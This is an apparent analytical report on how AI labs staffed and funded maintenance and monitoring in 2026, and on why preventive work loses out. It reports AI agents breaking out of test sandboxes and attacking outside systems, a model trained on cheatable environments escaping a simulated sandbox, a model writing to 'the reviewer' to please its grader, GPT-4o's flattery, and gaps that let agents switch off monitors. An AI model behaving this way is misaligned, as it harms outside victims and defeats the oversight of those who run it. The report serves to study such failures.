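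In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, adding no new ones until its checks had caught up. It rebuilt the system, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults, and reinstated those only after repairing them. Anthropic says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The work is a borderline case of upkeep because the environments are tools for building new models.

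Anthropic later tried to test how much this work helped. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or could be cheated, then put it into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because Anthropic chose these 80 environments for their faults, while a neglected system would have some faulty environments among many sound ones. Still, it provides some evidence of prevented failures, which maintenance staff can rarely show.

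Even with the engineers' move and the freeze, the work missed evaluations, "above all" those run by third parties, Anthropic wrote.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI says it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment after the attack, but does not say how many. It first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then allowed them back one workload at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, at most 39 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

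The attack was one of two reasons for the pause. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, a level that requires stronger safeguards during development. OpenAI kept working on customer products throughout the pause, according to Fortune (2026).

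| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Resumed under a new review process |
| Anthropic, from April | Most new product features | Until teams met their criteria | Most teams had returned by early summer |
| OpenAI, July 5–7 | Hacking tests, after an internal outage | About two days | Resumed; agents got out again on July 8 |
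| OpenAI, after July 20 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, after July 20 | Largest planned training run | At most 39 days | Restarted on August 28 |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Not stated | Resumed by August 31 with new rules for partners |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most had resumed by August 31 |

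OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Shelving a release hurts a lab more than a two-week pause in training, because customers may go to a competitor.

Anthropic did not pause training as broadly as OpenAI. In mid-August it said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated this as a split between two companies that were both preparing to go public. The difference is smaller if April is counted, when Anthropic took researchers off model building.

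Investigating the attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in compute, according to experts who spoke to Fortune. OpenAI also has the continuing expense of monitoring, which it now requires for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute (the processing power used to run models) for the work being monitored. This is a different quantity from the 20 percent OpenAI promised for superintelligence research in 2023. If a lab has 1,000 chips and 100 of them run agents that need monitoring, the monitors take another 20, or 2 percent of the total.

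That smaller share may last longer than the Superalignment pledge because a rule requires any team running a powerful agent to run the monitors too. Spending on upkeep therefore rises with use, and nobody has to ask for "flex" capacity every quarter. The new rules also reverse the decision that responders made on June 27. When the monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This requires few staff, but it gives the people doing the upkeep the authority to stop a test.

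The staff moves were temporary from the start. Most of Anthropic's teams had gone back before the July incidents. In its August post, Anthropic promises to redouble its security work but doesn't say how many of the 150 engineers stayed on or whether it moved any again. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards and alignment, and says many of them will need large efforts across the company, which suggests that Anthropic expects to borrow staff again.

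### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Both companies let in a few outsiders before the summer. In March, METR (2026) described sending one employee into Anthropic for three weeks to attack its systems for monitoring agents. Anthropic received the resulting 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted version. METR also assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally in February and March. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run outside their developers' control. The labs therefore had a published warning about loss of control, though not about this particular test.

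After the attack, OpenAI asked METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research for an independent analysis. Their 91-page report is detailed, but OpenAI limited it to events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune (2026). That window excluded the late-May sighting, the June 27 alert and the July 5 repair. METR and Redwood could examine how the agents behaved but had little scope to ask why staff had let the tests continue. That second question is more useful for understanding upkeep, and readers have to rely on OpenAI for the answer.

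The same two organizations also ran a pilot inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, each supplying one researcher. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they had access to the company's code, monitoring prompts and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They tried to estimate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable the monitors.

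METR looked at the agents inside OpenAI that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model and estimated that the monitoring system could cover between 75 and 94 percent of their activity, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, so up to a quarter had no monitor. It also found two settings that could switch monitoring off for new agents. The pilot covered the system as it stood on July 21, before most of the expansion. Two people found these gaps in three weeks, so more checking of this kind would have taken OpenAI very little time or staff.

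OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact it. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

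OpenAI staff had argued over how much METR should see of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, who worked with METR until OpenAI dismissed him in October, worried that METR would see too little (Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, carrying a Wall Street Journal report).

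In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

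These terms are better than those of the OpenAI pilot, and Anthropic had reportedly sought more control earlier in the talks. But the ban on examining architecture matters for maintenance, because a new design that lets models reason without writing out their thoughts could make the monitors much less useful. Outside evaluators might notice the effect in later tests, but they couldn't examine the design beforehand.

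In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that big banks have resident teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades, but he still preferred the arrangement to none. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

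Outside review has continued since the summer. METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August, then published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on October 20 and the other on November 5. OpenAI signed agreements with evaluators in November that put tighter limits on whom the evaluators may talk to.

### Before or after a visible failure

The summer could show that labs are able to put upkeep first, or that they do so only after an embarrassing failure. OpenAI's two responses in July favour the second reading. After an internal outage, it paused hacking tests for about two days and then restarted them. Two weeks later, after a failure involving the same agents and a victim outside the company, it stopped training for weeks and rebuilt its test systems. Publicity wasn't the only difference, since the second failure was more serious and leaders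 knew about the message board by then. But staff had enough information in late June to stop the test and chose to let it run.

Anthropic's April effort is the best evidence for the first reading. The company moved 150 engineers and paused new features, and some of its researchers stopped building models. No public incident forced it to do this, and it was competing with OpenAI for the same customers at the time. A lab can evidently do a lot of preventive maintenance when its leaders believe the risk is real.

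The difference may depend on who would be hurt. Much of the April work protected Anthropic's model weights, its customers' data and its own infrastructure. The work missed tests at third parties, where a fault could harm companies that had no dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI similarly monitored its own coding agents before it monitored hacking tests. This resembles the pattern in policy enforcement.

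A more charitable explanation is that both companies misjudged the risk. A sandboxed test with no internet access looked safe, and extending costly monitoring to it would have seemed wasteful. Neither company's account describes anyone asking for money or staff and being refused, as the Superalignment researchers were. If so, the companies paid too little attention to the risk, and without a better list of risks, a bigger budget might have been spent on the wrong ones.

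OpenAI has also paused a model over a problem that outsiders hadn't seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes withdrawing a long-running model from limited internal use after staff saw failures that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI used those failures to build new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down "a well loved system" despite some loss of speed. thezvi agreed that the decision was good news, but thought it was bad news that such a decision had to count as good news, and warned that fixing one problem after another leaves a "time bomb". The model was for internal use, so the pause slowed OpenAI's research without taking a product away from paying customers.

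## What figures on staff, research output and pay show

AI labs don't publish staff numbers by type of work, so nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its product engineers the company moved to upkeep in April 2026. Outsiders instead count mainly papers, job advertisements and chips. They usually count these for "safety", a term that covers safety research and much of upkeep.

### Safety as a share of what labs publish

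*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, compares the output of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its author collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini model used each title to estimate the probability that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded each safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to the results to see how each lab's share of safety work had changed over time.

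OpenAI's share had been rising, DeepMind's had risen slightly and Anthropic's had clearly fallen. The author concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work in 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The author also warned against comparing the labs too closely. DeepMind's index lists papers, while the other two companies choose what to put on their websites, and OpenAI seems choosier than Anthropic. The count gives equal weight to a short post and a two-year project, which the author called its biggest fault. The count also seems to have missed the separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. The author conceded that Anthropic's fall may mean only that its product teams have started to publish more.

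Labs also choose which research to publish. Suppose a lab runs 50 projects, 10 of them about safety. It publishes eight of the safety projects, because they reveal little to competitors, and four of the other 40. Safety is then 20 percent of its research but 67 percent of its publications. If the lab later publishes 12 of the other projects instead of four, safety's share of publications drops to 40 percent, although the research hasn't changed.

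The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, which is about six a year. If four of a lab's ten posts in one year are about safety, the 90 percent confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 15 to 70 percent. Fitting a curve across several years narrows the interval, but not enough to rank labs with similar shares.

This scheme has no category for upkeep. Anthropic's "A postmortem of three recent issues", about its three server faults in 2025, is one of the best pieces of writing on upkeep from any lab, but a program could not identify its subject from the title alone. Most upkeep leads to no publication anyway, so the study provides evidence about safety research but almost none about maintenance.

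### How many people work on safety

The best-known count of AI safety staff comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their combined staff of more than 11,000.

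Olson called her figures a rough estimate. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, attacks on a lab's own models, enforcement and policy are different jobs. Mentat also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If the total includes those staff, only about 170 are left for DeepMind and Anthropic combined, which seems too few to include everyone at the two labs who investigates abuse, builds classifiers and reruns tests.

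A number this small depends heavily on the definition used. If Olson had counted a month later and included the 150 engineers Anthropic moved, her total would have risen by 40 percent, to about 520 people, or 4.8 percent. People would disagree about whether those engineers were doing safety work, but they were certainly doing upkeep.

Safety's share of staff can also fall without anyone leaving. If the four labs hired 3,000 salespeople and kept all 373 safety staff, the share would drop from 3.4 to 2.7 percent. Much of the hiring at these companies is in sales, but Mentat treats a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff as a sign of faster capability hiring.

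Olson compares the investment in safety jobs to a "rounding error" next to the money that goes into more powerful systems. She may be right, but a headcount can't show it, and the comparison would make almost any group of employees look tiny, including Anthropic's model builders. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two thousand employees who cost $600,000 a year each would come to $300 million a quarter, or about 3 percent of that.

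### Sorting a hiring page

Job postings are more detailed than headcounts, and anyone can check them. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the open roles at several labs for Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and 28 percent of OpenAI's, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research jobs were 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

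Other counts group jobs differently. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, from Lindsay's Newsletter, put sales at about 40 percent for both companies. Its single category for AI safety, enforcement and security engineering mixes safety research with upkeep. In March, the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours similarly listed 38 Anthropic openings under safety, policy and security combined.

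An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), counted 58 trust and safety openings at OpenAI and 195 in sales, which it says were 29 percent of the total. Trust and safety would then be about 9 percent, slightly more than the share Denain and Hutcheson found for research two months earlier. The site says little about how it sorted the jobs. It also says OpenAI is hiring trust and safety staff to comply with government contracts and not out of "mission", but job titles can't show a company's motives.

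None of these counts separates upkeep from safety research, but the job titles can be used to attempt a rough split. This example uses Anthropic's own list of openings, *Join our team*, as it stood in April 2026. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, so anyone could repeat the exercise for other dates.

The count takes in two parts of that page, 59 openings in research and related engineering and 20 in Safeguards, the department that deals with misuse. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* advertisement describes a job monitoring models and building systems that detect unwanted behaviour, which is upkeep. Four of the 79 openings are for education staff and drop out. The other 75 fall into four groups:

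- 29 are in capability development, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and computer vision.
- 13 are in safety research, such as alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
- 24 are Safeguards jobs, four of which Anthropic lists among the research roles.
- Nine are for engineers whose work could serve either training or customers, such as those who manage inference or write low-level code for Google's TPU chips.

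The shares depend on where the unclear jobs go:

| What counts as upkeep | Capability development | Safety research | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only investigators, analysts and enforcement staff | 38 (51%) | 29 (39%) | 8 (11%) |
| All Safeguards jobs | 38 (51%) | 13 (17%) | 24 (32%) |
| Safeguards and the nine shared engineering jobs | 29 (39%) | 13 (17%) | 33 (44%) |
| The same, with six customer-support jobs added | 29 (36%) | 13 (16%) | 39 (48%) |

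Upkeep makes up between 11 and 48 percent of the same page, depending on which jobs are counted. The second row is the fairest. The first is too strict, because an engineer who retrains a classifier after fraudsters change their wording is doing upkeep just as much as the analyst who noticed the change. The third is too generous, because faster chips help to train the next model as well as serve the current one. Some support staff spot faults, like the agent in the Wren example, but many mostly explain to customers how the product works. The count leaves out product engineering and any reliability jobs that Anthropic lists elsewhere, so the true figure for upkeep may be higher.

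The upkeep share also depends on which total is used. By the rule in the second row, Anthropic's *Join our team* page of a month earlier had 19 upkeep openings out of 69, or 28 percent. That page listed 59 openings in research and related engineering. If those are the 12 percent that Denain and Hutcheson counted, Anthropic had about 490 openings in all, and the 19 upkeep jobs were 4 percent of them.

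The number of openings is also a poor guide to the number of staff. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. A team of 40 that loses a fifth of its members every year has eight jobs to advertise, while a stable team of 200 may have none. So a lot of openings in Safeguards could mean that Anthropic was expanding the department or that people kept leaving it. The 150 engineers who moved to security that April, the largest known shift of staff to upkeep at any lab, don't appear on the page because they were already employees.

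The April page listed almost twice as many Safeguards jobs as safety research jobs at Anthropic. The company therefore wasn't ignoring upkeep, though it could still be badly understaffed.

### What the jobs pay

Advertised pay at Anthropic varies by role. Its *Software Engineer, Safeguards* posting on a job board offers $320,000 to $425,000 a year. An advertisement quoted by the recruiting firm Zero G Talent offers $320,000 to $560,000 for a software engineer on Claude Code. Inference Jobs' *Frontier AI Jobs* lists $320,000 to $850,000 for a research engineer on the Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in models.

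| Job at Anthropic | Kind of work | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, Safeguards | Upkeep | $320,000–$425,000 |
| Software engineer, Claude Code | Mostly new product features | $320,000–$560,000 |
| Research engineer, Frontier Red Team | Safety research | $320,000–$850,000 |
| Specialists in severe harms | Testing and safeguards | Mid to upper $200,000s |

All three engineering jobs start at the same pay, so these advertisements show no penalty for upkeep work at the bottom of the scale. But the maximum pay for the Claude Code job is 32 percent higher than for the Safeguards job, and the Red Team maximum is twice the Safeguards one. The comparison between the two software engineering jobs is the most useful, because plenty of people could do either.

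The comparison still rests on only one pair of advertisements. A wide range usually means that the company would hire at several levels of seniority, so $850,000 is probably what a very senior researcher would get, not the normal rate. Advertised ranges also tend to leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a company whose value is rising fast. The table doesn't include anyone who trains models, so the gap between upkeep and capability development could be larger than any gap it shows.

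The specialists in the last row work on subjects such as weapons. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) presents their pay as evidence that Anthropic spends money on the dangers it fears. The company told Axios that it hires such experts to stress-test its systems and improve its defences before it releases a model. The specialists earn less than the engineers, but this is weak evidence of how Anthropic regards them, because chemists usually get lower offers elsewhere than programmers do.

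Comparing pay between labs is harder still. The same job board lists a Google DeepMind safety research post in London at $136,000 to $245,000, less than half of Anthropic's San Francisco range for similar work, though much of the gap is presumably due to location. OpenAI listed a senior safety job at $555,000 and filled it with someone from Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026). This appears to be Scandinaro's post as head of Preparedness, an executive job whose salary doesn't show what the testers on the team earned.

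The worst-paid upkeep work may not appear in any of these figures, because a contractor who reads flagged conversations for an hourly wage is in neither the lab's headcount nor its pay scale. Anthropic's April page listed one opening to manage vendors and contracts for Safeguards and another to manage support vendors, which suggests that outside firms do part of both jobs. Denain and Hutcheson found the same with data labelling. xAI had 27 openings for people who produce or label training data, while the other labs tend to outsource that work or hire for it less visibly.

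### Star packages, titles and credit

The largest sums go to people who build models. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, says standout researchers get packages of $5 million or more a year. He attributes this to scarcity, citing a technologist who told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model.

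The packages are good evidence of a pay gap at the very top, although the commentary names no recipients. They are weaker evidence of a gap in esteem. A researcher who knows how to train a leading model can take that knowledge to any competitor, so several companies bid for it. The engineer who has kept Wren's classifier running for two years also has rare knowledge, but only of that classifier, so no other employer would pay extra for it. Her lab can therefore underpay and undervalue her even if nobody there looks down on maintenance.

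Anthropic tells applicants that it treats engineers and researchers alike. Its 2025 careers page *Join the team* said that all research and engineering hires share the title Member of Technical Staff. Another careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that every Anthropic paper has engineers among its authors, often as first author. Both are recruiting claims, though outsiders could check the second against the papers.

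Neither claim covers much upkeep work. A common title helps somewhat by removing one visible mark of rank between the person who trains Claude and the person who builds its abuse monitors. But the title is for research and engineering hires, and it is unclear from the pages whether enforcement analysts get it. Credit on papers goes to engineers who worked on research, and restoring a broken server at night produces no paper to be credited on.

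The other evidence on credit is a handful of cases, such as Tao Lin being named in the acknowledgements of SWE-bench Verified. Hutchinson and colleagues describe dataset work as undervalued, but they are writing about the wider AI field, not staff at these companies.

No lab or former employee has published promotion rates or transfers by team, so much of what people say about the status of upkeep work at labs is based on impressions. It is plausible that ambitious engineers avoid Safeguards, that upkeep staff wait longer for promotion, and that those who can transfer to model training do so. The labs have the records to check. Anthropic, for example, could take the software engineers it hired in 2024 and compare the share promoted by the end of 2026 among those who joined Safeguards and those who joined training teams.

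### Why a lab's accounts don't isolate upkeep

Compute is the largest expense at these companies, and Epoch AI publishes the most careful outside estimates of it. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. For OpenAI, Epoch converted the company's own electrical power figures into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud bill, was 1.64 million.

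Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figure for Anthropic is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo OpenAI sent to investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters as much power as OpenAI, but its reported cloud spending for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's.

Epoch divides compute into research and development (R&D) and inference. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after a larger share went to R&D in 2024. Upkeep uses both. When a lab retrains Wren to answer nurses' questions about drug doses, it would count the chips as R&D. The fraud classifier runs alongside the model as it serves customers, so its chips probably count as inference. Neither category includes the salaries of the people who read its alarms. Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* describes a separate dataset with staff counts for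 the main companies, but those totals don't show how many staff do maintenance.

The labs' internal accounts probably use similar categories. Anthropic's April jobs page listed a "Compute Cost of Revenue Accountant", who presumably works out how much of the compute bill comes from serving customers. Investors need that figure to judge whether the company makes money on each sale. They have no comparable reason to ask how much it spends on correcting faults, so nobody has to calculate that.

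These categories can make a lab look very well maintained, depending on what counts as upkeep. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips and uses 500 for research and development and 500 to serve customers. Ten of the research chips are retraining a released model to fix a fault, and 20 of the customer-serving chips run classifiers. If only these count as upkeep, it takes 30 chips, or 3 percent. But someone could count all inference as upkeep, on the grounds that running a released model keeps it in use. Upkeep then takes 510 chips, or 51 percent.

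If the number of customers doubles, the lab needs 1,000 chips for inference, and 40 of them run classifiers. The generous measure of upkeep rises to 67 percent, even though the lab has fixed no more faults than before, while the narrow one stays at about 3 percent. Inference is closer to production than to maintenance, just as a bus company's fuel bill is part of running buses rather than repairing them.

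Companies also account for the same activity differently. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models. Anthropic pays for the chips behind those sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips and booked only 20 percent of the revenue. Epoch thinks the choice of accounting method can change its estimate of a lab's compute by 10 to 25 percent. Two labs that did the same upkeep could therefore report it as different shares of their compute.

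For these reasons, a percentage of a lab's budget said to go to maintenance, or to safety in general, isn't credible unless whoever quotes it explains what it includes and what it is a share of. None of the figures in circulation meets that standard for upkeep. Olson's 3.4 percent is a share of people and excludes an unknown number of maintenance staff. OpenAI's original 20 percent pledge and the 1 to 2 percent that the Superalignment team reportedly received were both about compute for research.

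## What the cases share, where they differ, and why preventive work loses out

Public data on staff and pay don't separate upkeep from other work, so comparing the seven cases gives better evidence of how labs treat it.

| Case | Kind of work | Link to revenue | What drew attention | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment compute, 2023–24 | Safety research | None in the short run | Its two leaders resigned | Closed the team and spread the pledge over all safety work |
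| OpenAI's safety reorganizations, 2024–26 | Advice, safety research, release tests | Indirect: tests can delay a launch | Faster releases, by OpenAI's account | Put safety staff under research |
| OpenAI's launch reports and testing time, 2025–26 | Release tests and reports | Indirect: tests can delay a launch | Press reports and Robinson's resignation | Defended its methods, then let outside assessors in earlier |
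| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Post-release fix | Strong, but flattery also raised usage | Users complained within days | Restored an older version and promised sycophancy tests |
| Grok's image abuse, 2025–26 | Policy enforcement | Weak: most victims weren't customers | Public outcry and regulators | Limited the tool to subscribers, then blocked such edits on X |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2024–26 | Evaluation refresh | Weak | Scores stalled | OpenAI audited the test and dropped it |
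| Staff moves at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Security, monitoring, test systems | Strong for a lab's own security, weak for tests run elsewhere | Anthropic's security team in April, the Hugging Face attack in July | Moved engineers and paused some training |

OpenAI appears in six of the seven rows and Google DeepMind in none, so any pattern here may reflect one company's habits. The sample is also biased toward failures because reporters write about them, so a lab that retrains its fraud classifier every week for two years without trouble doesn't appear in the table.

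### Known faults and cheap repairs

In most of these cases, someone noticed the problem before the company acted. Testers thought GPT-4o's new version felt off, X's safety staff warned managers about Grok, and an alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Leike's team spent months asking for chips. Better detection would have helped little, because the people who knew about the problems couldn't get anyone to act.

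The break-ins by Anthropic's models are the main exception. According to a follow-up letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic was moving 150 engineers to security that April, but none of them was looking for break-ins by the company's own models.

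The repairs were mostly cheap for companies that spend billions on chips. Reviewing OpenAI's coding tests, filtering Grok's photo edits and checking OpenAI's monitoring for gaps took, or would have taken, little staff time. The Superalignment team's compute and OpenAI's pauses in training were the expensive exceptions.

People failed to do this cheap work for different reasons. OpenAI's executives refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips and trusted usage figures over the people testing GPT-4o. X's safety staff had no control over what Grok posted. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had the job of re-examining SWE-bench Verified, and several teams each held part of the evidence before the Hugging Face attack. A bigger budget would have directly solved only the problem of the Superalignment team, which did no upkeep.

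Most of the repairs followed a failure that outsiders could see, but Anthropic acted earlier at least twice. Besides the April effort, Anthropic says that in February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please its grader. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments. Other labs may have made similar decisions without describing them.

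### The capability trap

Factories have long had the same difficulty with preventive work. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) tries to explain why firms often fail to adopt improvement methods that demonstrably work, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors.

In their model, a team's output is the hours it works multiplied by the quality of its process, which they call capability. Time spent on maintenance, training and finding the causes of faults adds to capability, usually after a delay, while wear and outdated procedures constantly reduce it. Managers who miss a target can press people to work more hours or to improve the process. Extra hours raise output at once, while improvement takes months.

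Suppose a team has 100 hours a week and spends 20 of them on prevention. Its process quality is 1, so the other 80 hours produce 80 units. Quality decays by 5 percent a week, and the 20 hours of prevention just make up for that. Then the team stops prevention and puts all 100 hours into production. (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the delay before prevention pays off.)

| Week after the switch | Output with prevention | Output without it | Total gain or loss so far |
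|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | +45 |
| 5 | 80 | 81 | +52 |
| 6 | 80 | 77 | +50 |
| 8 | 80 | 70 | +33 |
| 10 | 80 | 63 | +3 |
| 11 | 80 | 60 | −18 |

Output jumps to 100 and stays above the old level of 80 through the fifth week. It falls below 80 in the sixth, and by the end of the eleventh the losses have cancelled out the earlier gain. A manager who reviews the decision after a month will conclude that the prevention was a waste of time.

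If the team returns to 20 hours of prevention in the twelfth week, quality has already fallen to 0.57, so the remaining 80 hours produce about 46 units, compared with 57 if the team had continued without prevention. Output stays lower than it would have been without prevention for three weeks, and the team needs about 29 weeks to get back to 90 percent of its old quality. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "worse-before-better". A manager who is already behind on a target can't easily accept it. The result is a cycle called the capability trap, in which the team keeps skipping prevention, falls further behind and has even less time for it.

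Managers also tend to misjudge the effects of pressure. Suppose a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. Under pressure, people find two by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and quietly take the other four from training and maintenance. The manager sees six hours of extra output and credits the pressure with three times its real effect. When quality drops months later, the manager is likely to conclude that people are slacking off again. Workers also help to hide the problem. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed faults, hoping someone else's would come out first.

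The chemical company Du Pont shows that a large maintenance budget doesn't guarantee good maintenance. In 1991 it found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Its mechanics were busy repairing breakdowns that earlier maintenance would have prevented. Du Pont then used a role-playing game to teach staff about this problem and moved plants towards planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants weren't assigned at random, so those that joined may have been better run to begin with.

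At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a team using the same methods spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop butane from being burned off, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to fix it for eight years. The cheap repairs that AI labs left undone look similar.

### Which cases fit the trap

Anthropic's training environments fit Repenning and Sterman's account best, because by spring 2026 faults were piling up faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic froze all changes for a month, deliberately accepting that things would get worse before they got better. Repenning and Sterman also expect improvements to wear out sooner where products and people change quickly, as they do in an AI lab.

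OpenAI's quick restart of its hacking tests after the outage of early July 2026 resembles a factory's rush to keep its production line moving. The shorter testing periods before launches look like shortcuts too, since the damage from a missed fault comes after the launch. Robinson's account of overstretched colleagues resembles the factory accounts.

GPT-4o fits only partly. Leaving a sycophancy test out of the release process saved time and did no visible harm until April 2025, but OpenAI released the flawed version because its managers believed the usage figures, and nobody has said they were short of time. The SWE-bench delays don't fit, because there is no sign that overworked people had put off the audit. The Superalignment team doesn't fit either, because it wasn't maintaining a process that could decay.

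Repenning and Sterman's explanation fits Grok worst. They describe well-meaning managers who are misled by the delay before consequences appear. Musk reportedly regarded the restrictions themselves as the problem, so learning about the delay would not have changed his mind.

Refineries and AI labs also differ in who bears the damage from skipped maintenance. A refinery's own output eventually falls, but when a lab skips preventive work in enforcement, much of the damage falls on outsiders. Suppose the team in the example bears only half of the loss in quality. By its own count, output now stays above 80 until the eleventh week instead of the sixth. If the team bears only a fifth of the loss, output by its own count never falls below 80, and skipping prevention always looks like the right decision. Even managers who fully understood the trap would then have no commercial reason to leave it.

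The trap also occurs outside manufacturing. *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract, applies the idea to child abuse, American health care and the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. In each case, most of the people harmed were not the ones who had saved the money.

### Who gets the credit

"Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", by Repenning and Sterman, takes its title from an engineer at a car company. Firms caught in the trap reward people who save projects at the last minute, and over time those people fill the senior posts and promote others like themselves. One project leader told the researchers he had risen this way. At an AI lab, the staff who rebuilt a service overnight or sat in the GPT-4o war room would be the obvious people to get that kind of credit. Nobody has reported whether any of them were promoted, or what happened to the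 testers who had said the model felt off.

The best evidence on who gets credit in machine learning comes from people who prepare data. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as cancer detection, road safety and lending. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Work on models brought prestige and upward mobility, since papers about models helped people get jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track and brought little recognition, and tight deadlines and budgets often prevented people from making them.

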